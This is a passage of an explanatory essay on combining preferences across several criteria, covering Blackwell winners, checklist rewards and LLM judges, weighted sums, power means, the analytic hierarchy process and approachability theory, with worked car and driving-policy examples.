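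The theorem doesn't apply to an anonymous dataset of real pairwise comparisons, because real annotators are noisy and there are more than two of them. But a developer can avoid most of this problem by storing an annotator ID with every answer and repeating some questions. Storing demographic groups instead would work less well, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

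### Comfort, speed and the half-and-half mixture

Bhatia and colleagues give the example of a comfortable car A and a fast car B. Overall, 60% of people prefer A to B, but a majority prefers R, a half-and-half mixture of the two, to either car. Under the linearity assumption, R would win only 45% of overall comparisons against A.

Their explanation is that A does badly on speed and B on comfort, while R is acceptable on both. To see how this works, suppose A wins 90% of comparisons on comfort and B wins 90% on speed. Applying linearity to each criterion separately gives:

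| | On comfort | On speed |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 10% |
| B against A | 10% | 90% |
| R against A | 30% | 70% |
| R against B | 70% | 30% |

The lowest win rate of either car on any criterion is 10%, while R's is at least 30% on every criterion. Someone who wants to avoid a serious weakness on any criterion therefore has a reason to pick R, which the overall 60% does not show.

But these win rates can't fully explain why a majority prefers R to both cars. A scores the same against R as R does against B, 70% on comfort and 30% on speed. These scores match for any half-and-half mixture of A and B if linearity holds on every criterion. So if people's overall choices depended only on the two win rates, by the same rule for every pair, A would beat R whenever R beat B. R could then never beat both, however complicated the rule.

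The missing information is how comfortable and how fast each ride is. Suppose passengers rate A at 9 out of 10 for comfort and 3 for speed, and B at 3 for comfort and 9 for speed. Over many rides, R averages 6 on both. If most people won't accept a rating below 5 on either criterion, they will prefer R to either car, and 60% of them may still choose A when only A and B are on offer. These ratings also fit the table if each point of difference changes the win rate by about 6.7 percentage points. Comparisons on separate criteria show where each car is weak, but not whether passengers will tolerate the weakness.

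This doesn't undermine the proposal to look at criteria separately, but it does mean someone has to say what counts as acceptable, because the comparisons don't contain that information. The example's numbers are not measurements. In the conference version of the paper, Bhatia and colleagues call them "illustrative" of their user study, which compared mixtures of five policies.

### Do separate questions get better answers?

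Bhatia and colleagues give a second reason for splitting the question, which is that people answer simple questions more accurately. They argue that people fall back on rules of thumb when a question is complicated. They support this with psychological research on biases in judgement, but their own study doesn't test it.

It is hard to test whether people judge one criterion more reliably than the whole, because nobody knows the correct answer to "which ride is better?". But researchers can check whether the answers are consistent, for example by counting cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) say that merging several criteria into one verdict is one of the most common causes of cycles, an observation they credit to the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969).

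A simple rule of thumb shows how merging can do this. Imagine a passenger who ignores differences of less than five minutes and then picks the more comfortable ride, but picks the faster ride when the difference is larger:

| Ride | Time | Comfort rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 minutes | 5 |
| B | 34 minutes | 7 |
| C | 38 minutes | 9 |

The passenger prefers B to A and C to B, since each is more comfortable than the one before and only four minutes slower. But C is eight minutes slower than A, so the passenger prefers A to C, which completes the cycle. Separate questions about comfort and speed would produce no cycle, because the passenger would rank the options C, B, A on comfort and A, B, C on speed.

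A developer who has to choose one ride must still combine these two orders, and combining them can bring the cycle back. If three criteria rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, preferring the model in each pair that wins on more criteria produces a Condorcet cycle, with criteria in place of groups of voters.

Zhang and colleagues measured how judging each criterion separately affects a language-model judge's verdicts. They took 100 prompts, each with a checklist of requirements, and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chatbot from Alibaba, write several answers to each prompt. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-14B, then compared every pair of answers in two ways. In the joint version it gave one verdict based on the whole checklist, and in the split version it gave a separate verdict on each item. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the verdicts contained a cycle and how often no answer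 beat all the others.

Splitting lowered both rates but did not bring either to zero. With enough answers per prompt, both versions of the judge frequently produced cycles. Three answers contain only one set of three that could form a cycle, while ten answers contain 120, so a cycle rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of answers per prompt.

Some of the remaining cycles may be noise. If three answers are equally good on an item and the judge chooses between each pair at random, its verdicts form a cycle a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues averaged repeated verdicts and showed the answers in both orders, which should remove most position bias but leaves some randomness. Narrow checklist items probably make ties more common, since many answers satisfy them equally well.

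The improvement is also smaller than it may look if the whole checklist must be free of cycles, because the rate for split verdicts is an average over single items. If each of five items independently produced a cycle on 20% of prompts, 67% of prompts would have a cycle on at least one item. A joint judge with cycles on 40% of prompts would have twice the split judge's average rate, even though fewer of its prompts would be affected.

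Consistent answers can still be wrong. A judge that always calls the longer answer more accurate, for example, will never produce a cycle. There is some evidence that splitting improves more than consistency. Zhang and colleagues' models did better on most chat benchmarks when trained on split verdicts instead of joint ones, but both the training signal and the benchmark scores came from language-model judges. It remains a plausible assumption that people judge one criterion more reliably than the whole. The obvious experiment is to ask the same people both kinds of question twice and see which answers change less.

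### Fixed lists and checklists

The simplest source of criteria is a list that the developer writes once. Bhatia and colleagues asked the same five questions about every pair of driving policies. A fixed list lets the developer add every answer about comfort, for example, to the same preference matrix, whichever road the cars were on. This approach works well when the task stays much the same.

Chatbot requests have so little in common that a short list of criteria covering all of them has to be vague. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' instructions to the judge, a user asks for a vegan meat substitute that suits someone allergic to soy and gluten, with a factually detailed and humorous explanation in a single sentence. "Helpfulness" is too broad to capture these requirements, while a checklist could have separate items for the allergies, the length, the facts and the humour. Under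 the instructions, "Mushrooms are tasty" is much worse on factual detail than a long sentence about their flavour, even though the long sentence counts as unfunny.

Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) built their checklists for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* with a language model. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the process starts from real conversations between users and chatbots:

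1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads a user's prompt and writes a checklist for it.
2. A judge scores each candidate answer on each item.
3. Another language model sets the weight of each item, and the weighted scores add up to one reward.
4. Training pushes the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and away from the lowest-scoring one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model that Viswanathan and colleagues released, with GPT-5-mini as the judge on the two chat benchmarks:

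| Test | Before checklist training | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length | 25.3 | 28.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 42.4 | 42.2 |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 71.2 | 67.8 |

Scores rose modestly on AlpacaEval and hardly changed on Arena-Hard. They fell on IFEval, which is a poor result for a method built on checking requirements. These figures compare a model before and after training, so they don't isolate the benefit of checklists over a single overall score. Zhang and colleagues cite the original paper's finding that checklists written for each prompt work better than four fixed criteria applied to every answer.

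In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues have a language model grade answers using a rubric, which is a written set of grading criteria. The grades can serve as a reward for tasks where no program can check the answer. Zhang and colleagues group this work with the checklists, as an attempt to make verdicts more consistent by having the judge consider several criteria explicitly.

Checklists make finished models harder to compare. The number and content of the criteria change with every prompt, so there is no single "humour" matrix to fill in. To compute a win rate between two models, Zhang and colleagues average over the items of each checklist and then over the prompts. An item on a two-item checklist therefore counts for half of its prompt's score, while an item on a ten-item checklist counts for only a tenth.

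### How a list of criteria goes wrong

When two criteria overlap, averaging can count the same concern twice, even if nobody decided it should. Suppose car A beats car B 80% of the time on "less aggressive" and on "less collision risk", but only 20% of the time on speed. The average over the three criteria is 60%, so A wins. If the developer merges the two safety questions into one, the average falls to 50% and the cars tie. The driving study by Bhatia and colleagues may have this problem, since a reviewer of the paper noted that some of its five criteria seemed correlated and others nearly opposite.

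Correlation alone doesn't prove that two criteria are redundant. A car that brakes smoothly may really be both safer and more comfortable. The correlation can also come from a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the answer to every question. A passenger who enjoyed the quiet cabin may call the car safer without having noticed anything about its safety. In the extreme case, passengers give their overall verdict in answer to every question, and the developer learns no more from five answers than from one.

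The developer could tell these apart by showing people the same ride twice, with more cabin noise in one version. If the noise is unrelated to safety, people should pick each version as safer 50% of the time. If they pick the quiet version 65% of the time, the extra 15 points are a halo effect.

Language-model judges may have the same weakness, and their instructions can encourage it. In their prompt for a single checklist item, Zhang and colleagues tell the judge to ignore qualities that the item doesn't mention. But they also define the top score as clearly better at "balancing all relevant aspects of the instruction". A judge that follows this definition will let its overall impression affect its verdict on every item, so the verdicts may be less independent than they appear.

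Missing criteria are harder to detect because people are never asked about them. A checklist generated from a prompt is likely to miss wishes that the user didn't type, such as wanting ingredients that are easy to buy. The best safeguard is probably to keep asking for an overall comparison as well. If someone prefers A on every listed criterion but B overall, either one of the answers is a mistake or something that matters to that person is missing from the list.

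This check works for individuals but can mislead when applied to totals. Imagine five passengers who each prefer the car that wins on more of their criteria:

| Passenger | Safer | Faster | More comfortable | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | A | B |
| 4 | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |

A wins 60% of the comparisons on every criterion but only 40% of the overall comparisons, even though no criterion is missing and nobody has made a mistake. This is a version of Anscombe's paradox, in which taking the majority's side on each issue can produce a package that most voters reject. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer study the paradox for votes on several yes-or-no issues in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. A developer who kept only the totals might waste time looking for a fourth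 criterion. Keeping each passenger's answers together avoids this, because the answers of passengers 1 to 3 explain the result.

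## Weights, thresholds and other ways to settle trade-offs between criteria

Even when the developer has a complete list of criteria and reliable answers on each, usually no car is best on all of them. Someone has to decide how much comfort to give up for more speed. The best-known method is to give each criterion a weight and add up the weighted scores, but other rules can lead to a different choice from the same scores.

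### The rules on one example

Take four cars with scores between 0 and 1:

| Car | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable car | 1 | 0 |
| Fast car | 0 | 1 |
| All-rounder | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Dud | 0.40 | 0.30 |

**Pareto-optimality.** An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. The all-rounder beats the dud on both criteria, so the dud is not Pareto-optimal, but the other three cars are. This test requires no view on which criterion matters more, so it rarely leaves a single option. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, likewise note that in complex decisions one can discard the options that are not Pareto-optimal, but often no option is best on every objective.

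A **weighted sum** multiplies each criterion's score by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. With weights of 0.6 on comfort and 0.4 on speed, the comfortable car gets 0.60, the all-rounder 0.45, the fast car 0.40 and the dud 0.36.

**Minimum thresholds.** An option is acceptable if it reaches a set minimum on every criterion. With a minimum of 0.4, only the all-rounder qualifies. At 0.3 the dud qualifies too, and at 0.5 no option does, so the developer may need a second rule to choose an option.

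Under **strict priority**, the option that is best on the most important criterion wins, and the next criterion is used only to break ties. If comfort comes first, the comfortable car wins despite its speed of 0. Win rates from real data seldom tie exactly, so the second criterion would rarely matter. Treating small differences as ties gives the second criterion more influence but can produce cycles, as it did for the passenger who ignored differences of less than five minutes.

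**Power means.** One formula covers the weighted sum, the worst score and everything between them. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use it to combine the objectives of a language model:

M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₖxₖᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

The x's are the scores, which must not be negative, and the w's are the weights. At p = 1, the formula is the weighted sum. As p falls, low scores count for more. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the weighted product, which multiplies the scores after raising each to the power of its weight. As p approaches minus infinity, only the worst score matters and the weights have no effect.

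With equal weights and p = 0.5, the comfortable car and the fast car each score 0.25, and the all-rounder scores 0.45. The all-rounder ranks first for any p below about 0.87, so a small departure from the weighted sum changes the choice.

The rules don't always disagree this much. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, score four unnamed options on three criteria, rescaled so that the best option on each criterion gets 1:

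| Option | Criterion 1 (weight 25%) | Criterion 2 (33%) | Criterion 3 (42%) | Weighted sum | Weighted product | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.685 | 0.620 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.665 | 0.627 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.839 | 0.833 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.829 | 0.806 | 0.57 |

Option 3 ranks first on all three measures and is the only option that reaches 0.6 on every criterion. The sum and the product rank only options 1 and 2 differently, because option 1's score of 0.36 lowers the product more than the sum. Under strict priority, though, option 3 can't win whichever criterion comes first, because it doesn't have the highest score on any of them.

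### What weights cannot select

No weights make the all-rounder win in the first example. If comfort has weight w, the comfortable car scores w and the fast car scores 1 − w. At least one of these scores is always 0.5 or more, while the all-rounder always scores 0.45. Yet the all-rounder is Pareto-optimal and has the highest minimum score of the four cars. On a graph with comfort on one axis and speed on the other, it lies below the straight line between the comfortable car and the fast car, and a weighted sum cannot select a point below that line.

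A defender of weights can answer that the developer should allow mixtures. If a mixture scores the average of the options in it, using the comfortable car half the time and the fast car the other half scores 0.5 on both criteria. That beats the all-rounder, so the all-rounder is no longer Pareto-optimal. Once all mixtures are allowed, every Pareto-optimal choice has the highest weighted sum for some set of weights.

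But the half-and-half mixture has the highest sum only when the weights are equal. Equal weights also give 0.5 to the comfortable car, the fast car and every other mixture of the two, so the half-and-half mixture is never the only option with the highest sum.

Bhatia and colleagues prove that weights can fail in this way with comparisons too. In their example, model 1 always beats model 2 on the first criterion and always loses to it on the second. These are the win rates, with the first criterion before the slash and the second after it:

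| | Against model 1 | Against model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% |
| **Model 2** | 0% / 100% | 50% / 50% |
| **Half-and-half mixture** | 25% / 75% | 75% / 25% |

Each model on its own has a win rate of 0% somewhere. The half-and-half mixture never falls below 25%, and no other mixture does as well. Now combine the two criteria into one preference matrix, with weight w on the first. Model 1 beats model 2 with a share of exactly w, which leaves three cases:

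- If w is above 50%, model 1 is the von Neumann winner.
- If w is below 50%, model 2 is.
- If w is exactly 50%, every comparison is a tie and every mixture is a von Neumann winner.

A target set of acceptable win rates can single out the half-and-half mixture, but no choice of weights can. This is also true with less extreme numbers, such as when model 1 wins 90% on one criterion and 10% on the other. A weighted average of linear win rates is itself linear, so a mixture of two models can never beat both. Using weights therefore brings back the assumption about overall comparisons that Bhatia and colleagues wanted to avoid.

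The half-and-half mixture is not necessarily what people should want. If the car picks one of the two models before each ride, every passenger still gets the worse model on one criterion. The 25% is an average over many rides, so it mainly appeals to someone who is responsible for all of them or who rides often.

### Where the weights come from

Weights set a rate of exchange between criteria. Keeney and Raiffa describe the underlying question as how much of one objective a person would give up for a fixed improvement in another. With weights of 60% on comfort and 40% on speed, a gain of 3 points of speed offsets a loss of 2 points of comfort.

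The most direct way to set the weights is to ask people how much each criterion matters. In their driving study, Bhatia and colleagues had users rate the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5. The average weights were 22% for low collision risk, 21% for being less aggressive, 20% for quickness, 19% for predictability and 18% for being conservative. Weights this close to equal give nearly the same result as a plain average. People may care about all five criteria equally, but averaging would also give nearly equal weights if the users disagreed sharply about which criteria mattered.

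Ratings of importance also leave out how much the options differ. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes the standard form, in which each criterion's value runs from 0 for its worst level to 1 for its best. The weight then measures how much the person cares about moving from the worst level to the best. If all the candidate cars are almost equally safe, safety should get a small weight even from someone who considers it the most important criterion.

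Regression estimates the weights without asking anyone how important each criterion is. The developer collects comparisons both overall and on each criterion, then finds the weights that best predict the overall win rates from the win rates on the criteria. Bhatia and colleagues minimise the sum, over all pairs of models, of the squared difference between the overall win rate and the weighted sum of the win rates on the criteria. If a car wins 90% of comparisons on comfort, 10% on speed and 60% overall, weights of 62.5% on comfort and 37.5% on speed fit exactly, because 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 10% = 60%.

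Weights that suit one pair may not suit another. Two comparisons from the driving study involve three policies: A drives slowly in the right-hand lane, B drives as fast as it can in the left-hand lane, and C drives cautiously but still makes progress.

| | Less aggressive | More predictable | Quicker | More conservative | Less collision risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64% | 57% | 16% | 59% | 52% | 39% |
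| C against B | 70% | 70% | 11% | 68% | 68% | 70% |

Quickness needs a weight of at least 36% to give 39% for the first pair, because A wins a majority on everything else, but a weight of zero to give 70% for the second. This may be because people mind slowness more when a car is crawling, in which case no fixed weight on quickness is right. However, putting 10% of the weight on quickness and the rest on collision risk misses both overall figures by less than 10 points, and with only around 50 participants, chance could account for much of that.

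Xiong and Singh point out that weights are usually unknown in practice and propose learning them from how often people report each objective in their preferences. This could give too little weight to a criterion on which the options seldom differ, since people would rarely have a reason to mention it.

### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process gets weights from pairwise comparisons of the criteria themselves. For each pair, the person says how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 (equal importance) through 3 (moderately more important), 5 (strongly) and 7 (very strongly) to 9 (extremely). Wang and Rangaiah work through a matrix with three criteria, which could be safety, comfort and speed:

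| | Safety | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Comfort** | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Speed** | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1 |

The person gives only the three numbers above the diagonal, and the ones below are their reciprocals. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1. This means that multiplying the matrix M by the list of weights w gives back the same list times a constant λ, so Mw = λw, where λ is the largest number for which this is possible. With three criteria there is a shortcut:

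1. Multiply the entries in each row, which gives 15, 1.333 and 0.05.
2. Take the cube roots, which are 2.466, 1.101 and 0.368.
3. Divide each by their total of 3.935.

The weights are 62.7% for safety, 28.0% for comfort and 9.4% for speed.

The three judgements are not quite consistent. If safety is 3 times as important as comfort and comfort is 4 times as important as speed, safety should be 12 times as important as speed, but the person said 5. The weights spread the disagreement evenly across them, making safety 2.2 times as important as comfort, comfort 3.0 times as important as speed, and safety 6.7 times as important as speed.

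Saaty measures the inconsistency through λ, which equals the number of criteria n when the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1). The consistency ratio is this index divided by the average index of randomly filled matrices, which is 0.58 for three criteria. Here λ is 3.086, so the index is 0.043 and the ratio is 0.074. By convention, a ratio of up to 0.1 is acceptable, and above that the person should revise the answers.

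This cutoff can accept confused answers and reject clear ones. Wang and Rangaiah allow decimals on the scale, so a person could say that safety is 1.4 times as important as comfort, comfort 1.4 times as important as speed, and speed 1.4 times as important as safety. These answers are circular, yet they pass with a ratio of 0.099. Suppose another person thinks that safety is 5 times as important as comfort and comfort 5 times as important as speed. Safety should then be 25 times as important as speed, but the scale stops at 9, and even an answer of 9 gives a ratio of 0.101, which fails.

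The process can also rank the options. The person compares them in pairs on each criterion, and the same calculation turns the answers into scores. The last step is a weighted sum of those scores, which *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1999) lists as "additive synthesis". This sum can't select a compromise like the all-rounder either, however carefully the person compares the criteria.

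### When adding is justified

Weighted sums remain popular because they are easy to compute and anyone can see how much each criterion contributed to the total. They can also handle many criteria. Smith and Dyer cite a study that used an additive formula with 134 attributes to evaluate 43 systems concepts for the US Air Force.

Weighted sums have another advantage when scores are learned from comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit depends only on differences between scores, so adding any constant to all the scores on a criterion doesn't change the predictions. It doesn't change the ranking by weighted sum either, but it can change which option has the highest worst score. If every car in the first example gets an extra point for comfort, the fast car moves to (1, 1) and overtakes the all-rounder when cars are ranked by their worst score, though nobody's preferences have changed. A developer therefore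 has to fix the zero point of each criterion before using power means on learned scores.

The theoretical case comes from additive utility theory, which gives the conditions under which a formula of the form v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ) can reproduce a person's ranking of all options. Each v is the person's value function for one attribute. Smith and Dyer, citing Keeney and Raiffa among others, state that for three or more attributes, such a formula exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This result assumes some technical conditions, including that the ranking is complete and has no cycles.

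Suppose the attributes are split into two groups, and a person finds levels y of the first group at least as good as levels x when the second group is at some level z. Preferential independence requires the person to still find y at least as good as x at every other level of the second group. The attributes are mutually preferentially independent if this holds for every split.

For example, a passenger might give up some comfort for more speed in a safe car, but keep the comfort in a car with bad brakes, where going fast is frightening. The trade-off between comfort and speed then depends on safety, so no additive formula can fit this passenger's ranking, whatever its weights.

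Even when the condition holds, the scores may need rescaling before one can add them. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality (from 0 for a state comparable to death to 1 for perfect health), the square root of its length in years and a term for consumption. These preferences satisfy the condition because the logarithms of the three factors add up. If an analyst asks which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the correct answer for an additive formula is 0.447, although 0.6 is the natural answer. The person would give up the same number of years to go from 0.2 to 0.447 as to go from 0.447 to 1.

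An analyst who adds up the natural answers can get the ranking wrong. With consumption fixed, the person prefers 25 years at quality 0.5 (0.5 × 5 = 2.5) to 4 years in perfect health (1 × 2 = 2). Suppose quality ranges from 0.2 to 1 and length from 0 to 50 years. If the analyst rescales quality and the square root of length to run from 0 to 1 and weights them equally, the 4 years score higher, at 0.64 against 0.54.

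A weighted sum of win rates carries the same risk. It treats a rise from 10% to 20% on safety as worth as much as a rise from 80% to 90%, which the theorem does not imply. The theorem also applies to one person with a consistent ranking, whereas win rates usually combine many people's judgments. Additive utility theory can therefore justify adding suitably scaled values for one person, but it does not by itself justify a weighted average of a population's win rates.

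### Losses that nothing makes up for

A weighted sum trades criteria off at a constant rate, so a large enough gain on one can make up for any loss on another. With equal weights, a car whose comfort score rises from 0.5 to 1 while its safety score falls from 0.5 to 0 keeps the same total, though most passengers would refuse that trade. Raising the weight on safety means that more comfort is needed to offset the same loss of safety, but it doesn't rule out such trades in general. It also makes the developer give up more comfort for tiny safety improvements in a car that is already very safe.

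The weighted product penalizes a loss more heavily the lower the score already is, and a score of zero disqualifies an option. Wang and Rangaiah consider this a strength for cautious decisions but also a weakness. The weakness is serious for win rates, because a zero may be due to sampling chance. A model that truly wins 20% of its safety comparisons has about an 11% chance of losing all of its first ten.

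Rescaling creates a different problem, which affects sums and products alike. In Wang and Rangaiah's example, the original scores on the second criterion are 500 for option 3 and 400 for option 4, and the best option has 700. Suppose a fifth option arrives with 1,400 on this criterion but very poor scores on the other two. Dividing by the new maximum halves everyone else's score on the second criterion, where option 3 had its advantage over option 4. Option 4 now wins by 0.735 to 0.721, even though the newcomer itself finishes last. (Win rates don't need this rescaling, but a model's average win rate still depends on which opponents are on the list.)

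Since each rule has its own weakness, one can use several in turn. In *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey for the RAND Corporation, MacCrimmon (1968) concludes that a combination is often more reasonable than any single method. A developer could first discard the dominated cars, then those below a minimum for safety, and compare the rest by a weighted sum. The minimum removes cars so unsafe that no other advantage could make up for it, so the weights only have to settle trade-offs among cars that are safe enough.

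Setting thresholds also takes judgement. For one of their target sets, Bhatia and colleagues chose minimum win rates of 40% on collision risk, 20% on quickness and 30% on each of the other three criteria before they collected any data. The developer also has to decide which opponents the minimum applies to, because a car that wins 40% of its safety comparisons against a careful driver may be very safe, while one that wins 40% against a reckless driver is probably dangerous.

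## Target sets and the Blackwell winner

If a developer sets minimum win rates, such as 40% on collision risk and 20% on quickness, there may be no car or mixture of cars that reaches all of them against every opponent. Bhatia and colleagues therefore look for the mixture that comes closest, which they call the Blackwell winner. They treat the minimums as one example of a target set, a set of results that the developer declares acceptable. The Blackwell winner is named after the mathematician David Blackwell, who brought target sets into game theory in 1956.

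### From win rates to a target set

A score vector lists one model's win rates against another, with one number for each criterion. The comfortable car A wins 90% of its comparisons with the fast car B on comfort and 10% on speed, so A's score vector against B is (90%, 10%). The preference tensor contains a score vector for every pair of models. Mixtures also have score vectors, and those of the half-and-half mixture R are (30%, 70%) against A and (70%, 30%) against B.

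The target set S contains the score vectors that the developer would accept. With two criteria, S is a region in a square, with comfort along one side and speed along the other. Bhatia and colleagues draw a rectangular region, which requires at least 40% on both criteria, and a region with a slanted edge, which requires at least 30% on both and a total of at least 90%. The second region combines minimum thresholds with a weighted sum, so extra comfort makes up for an equal loss of speed along the slanted edge, but only until speed has fallen to 30%.

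R barely meets the slanted target, since its scores against each car add up to 100% and none is below 30%. No other mixture of the two cars meets it, because more of A would push the speed score against B below 30%, and more of B would push the comfort score against A below 30%. No mixture meets the rectangular target.

A target set has to be monotone, meaning that if it contains a score vector, it also contains every vector that is at least as high on each criterion. Otherwise, the developer could reject a car for being too comfortable. Each criterion should therefore be worded so that winning more comparisons is always better, which is why one question in the driving study was which car was "less aggressive". Wording can't always achieve this. Another question was which car was "more conservative", and many passengers probably want some caution but not as much as they can get.

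Bhatia and colleagues also restrict their results to convex target sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Convexity makes the winner easier to compute, and it also matters because the opponent can be a mixture. R's score vector against a mixture of A and B lies on the line between (30%, 70%) and (70%, 30%). If a convex target contains both ends, it contains the whole line, so the developer only has to check R against A and against B.

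Suppose instead that the developer would accept 70% on either criterion, whatever the score on the other. This target set isn't convex. R passes against A and against B, but against another half-and-half mixture it scores (50%, 50%) and fails. Requiring convexity therefore excludes some preferences a developer might have, such as being happy with a very comfortable car or a very fast one but not with a mediocre one.

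### The smallest worst-case distance

A target is achievable if some mixture has an acceptable score vector against every opponent. If there is no such mixture, one can still measure how far each mixture falls short. The distance ρ(u, S) from a score vector u to the target set is the distance from u to the closest point of S. The Blackwell winner is the mixture π that solves

min over π of max over π′ of ρ(P(π, π′), S)

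Here π′ is the opponent, which may also be a mixture, and P(π, π′) is the score vector of π against π′. For each mixture, the developer finds the opponent that puts the mixture's score vector farthest from the target, then picks the mixture for which this distance is smallest.

The definition also needs a rule for combining shortfalls on several criteria into one distance. In their experiments, Bhatia and colleagues use the maximum norm, which counts only the largest shortfall. The choice of rule can change the winner. Suppose that against their worst opponents, one mixture falls 20 points short on both comfort and speed, while another falls 30 points short on comfort alone. The first mixture is closer to the target set under the maximum norm, because its largest shortfall is 20 points rather than 30. If the shortfalls are added instead, the second is closer, because its total is 30 points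 rather than 40.

The extreme two-model example is small enough to solve by hand. Model 1 always wins on comfort and model 2 always wins on speed, and the target is at least 1/2 on both. Let p be the probability that the mixture uses model 1:

| Opponent | Comfort | Speed | Distance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | p/2 | 1 − p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |
| Model 2 | (1 + p)/2 | (1 − p)/2 | p/2 |

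Against model 1, the mixture wins half the comfort comparisons when it also uses model 1 and none when it uses model 2. Its comfort score is therefore p/2, which is (1 − p)/2 below the target, while its speed score meets the target. Against model 2, only its speed score is below the target, by p/2.

The worst distance is the larger of p/2 and (1 − p)/2. At p = 0.7, for example, the two are 0.35 and 0.15, so the worst distance is 0.35. They are equal at p = 1/2, and any other value of p makes one of them larger. The Blackwell winner is therefore the half-and-half mixture, with a distance of 1/4. (Only one criterion falls short against each opponent, so adding up the shortfalls gives the same answer here.)

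If the developer cares less about speed and lowers its minimum to 30%, the two distances become (1 − p)/2 and p/2 − 0.2, which are equal at p = 0.7. The winner then uses the comfortable model 70% of the time and falls 15 points short.

### Weighted sums and von Neumann winners as special cases

With a single criterion and the target [1/2, 1], the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner, because a mixture's distance from the target is zero exactly when it wins at least half its comparisons against every opponent.

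Weighted sums correspond to target sets with a flat boundary, which mathematicians call half-spaces. For weights w on k criteria, Bhatia and colleagues use the set

S_w = {r : w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ ≥ 1/2}

of all score vectors r whose weighted sum is at least 1/2. Combine the preference matrices with these weights, and take a von Neumann winner of the combined matrix. It scores at least 1/2 against every opponent, so its score vectors all lie in S_w and its distance is zero under any norm. The argument also works in reverse, so the two rules always pick the same mixtures.

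Drawing the half-space shows what a set of weights permits. With 60% on comfort and 40% on speed, the half-space contains the score vector (84%, 0%), because 0.6 × 84% is just over 50%. A car could therefore lose every comparison on speed and still be acceptable. Requiring at least 50% on both criteria gives a region whose boundary has a corner instead of a straight slope.

Power means define a family of target sets that runs from the half-space to the corner. Each set contains the score vectors whose power mean is at least 1/2. With an exponent of 1, the set is the half-space. As the exponent falls, the boundary bends more sharply around the point where every score is 1/2, and in the limit the set becomes the corner. All these sets are monotone and convex.

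### Why the target can be out of reach

A von Neumann winner always gets 50% on one criterion, so it may seem odd that nobody can guarantee 50% on two. The guarantee for one criterion rests on the minimax theorem, under which announcing first costs nothing. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) studied games in which the payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single one. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, distinguish two things a player might be able to do with a target set in such a game:

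- The set is satisfiable if the player has one strategy that puts the payoff in the set whatever the opponent does.
- It is response-satisfiable if, for every strategy the opponent might announce, the player has a reply that puts the payoff in the set.

When the payoff is a single number and the target is "at least c", the minimax theorem makes two conditions equivalent: the player can reach the target after hearing the opponent's strategy, and the player has one strategy that reaches it against every opponent. This equivalence can fail when the payoff is a list of numbers, as Abernethy and colleagues show with a simple game. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1, the payoff is the pair of numbers, and the target contains all pairs of equal numbers. A player who hears the opponent's number can reach the target by repeating it, but no number chosen in advance equals every number the opponent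 might pick.

With pairwise comparisons, the player can copy the opponent's mixture and tie on every criterion, so a target of 50% on every criterion is always response-satisfiable. In the two-model example, though, even the best mixture the developer can announce in advance falls 25 points short of this target against some opponent.

Blackwell's theorem concerns what happens when the two sides play the game again and again. A set is approachable if the player can make the average payoff converge to it, no matter what the opponent does. The theorem says that a closed convex set is approachable if and only if it is response-satisfiable. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, describes the strategy that Blackwell used to prove it. In every round, the player does the following:

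1. Find the point of the target set closest to the average payoff so far.
2. Draw the flat boundary through that point, at a right angle to the gap between it and the average.
3. Choose a mixture whose expected payoff lies on the target's side of the boundary, whatever the opponent plays.

The gap works like a set of weights, larger for criteria that are further behind. These weights reduce the payoff to a single number, so the minimax theorem applies again and the required mixture exists. *Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring* (2011) calls Blackwell's condition for convex sets a direct consequence of the minimax theorem.

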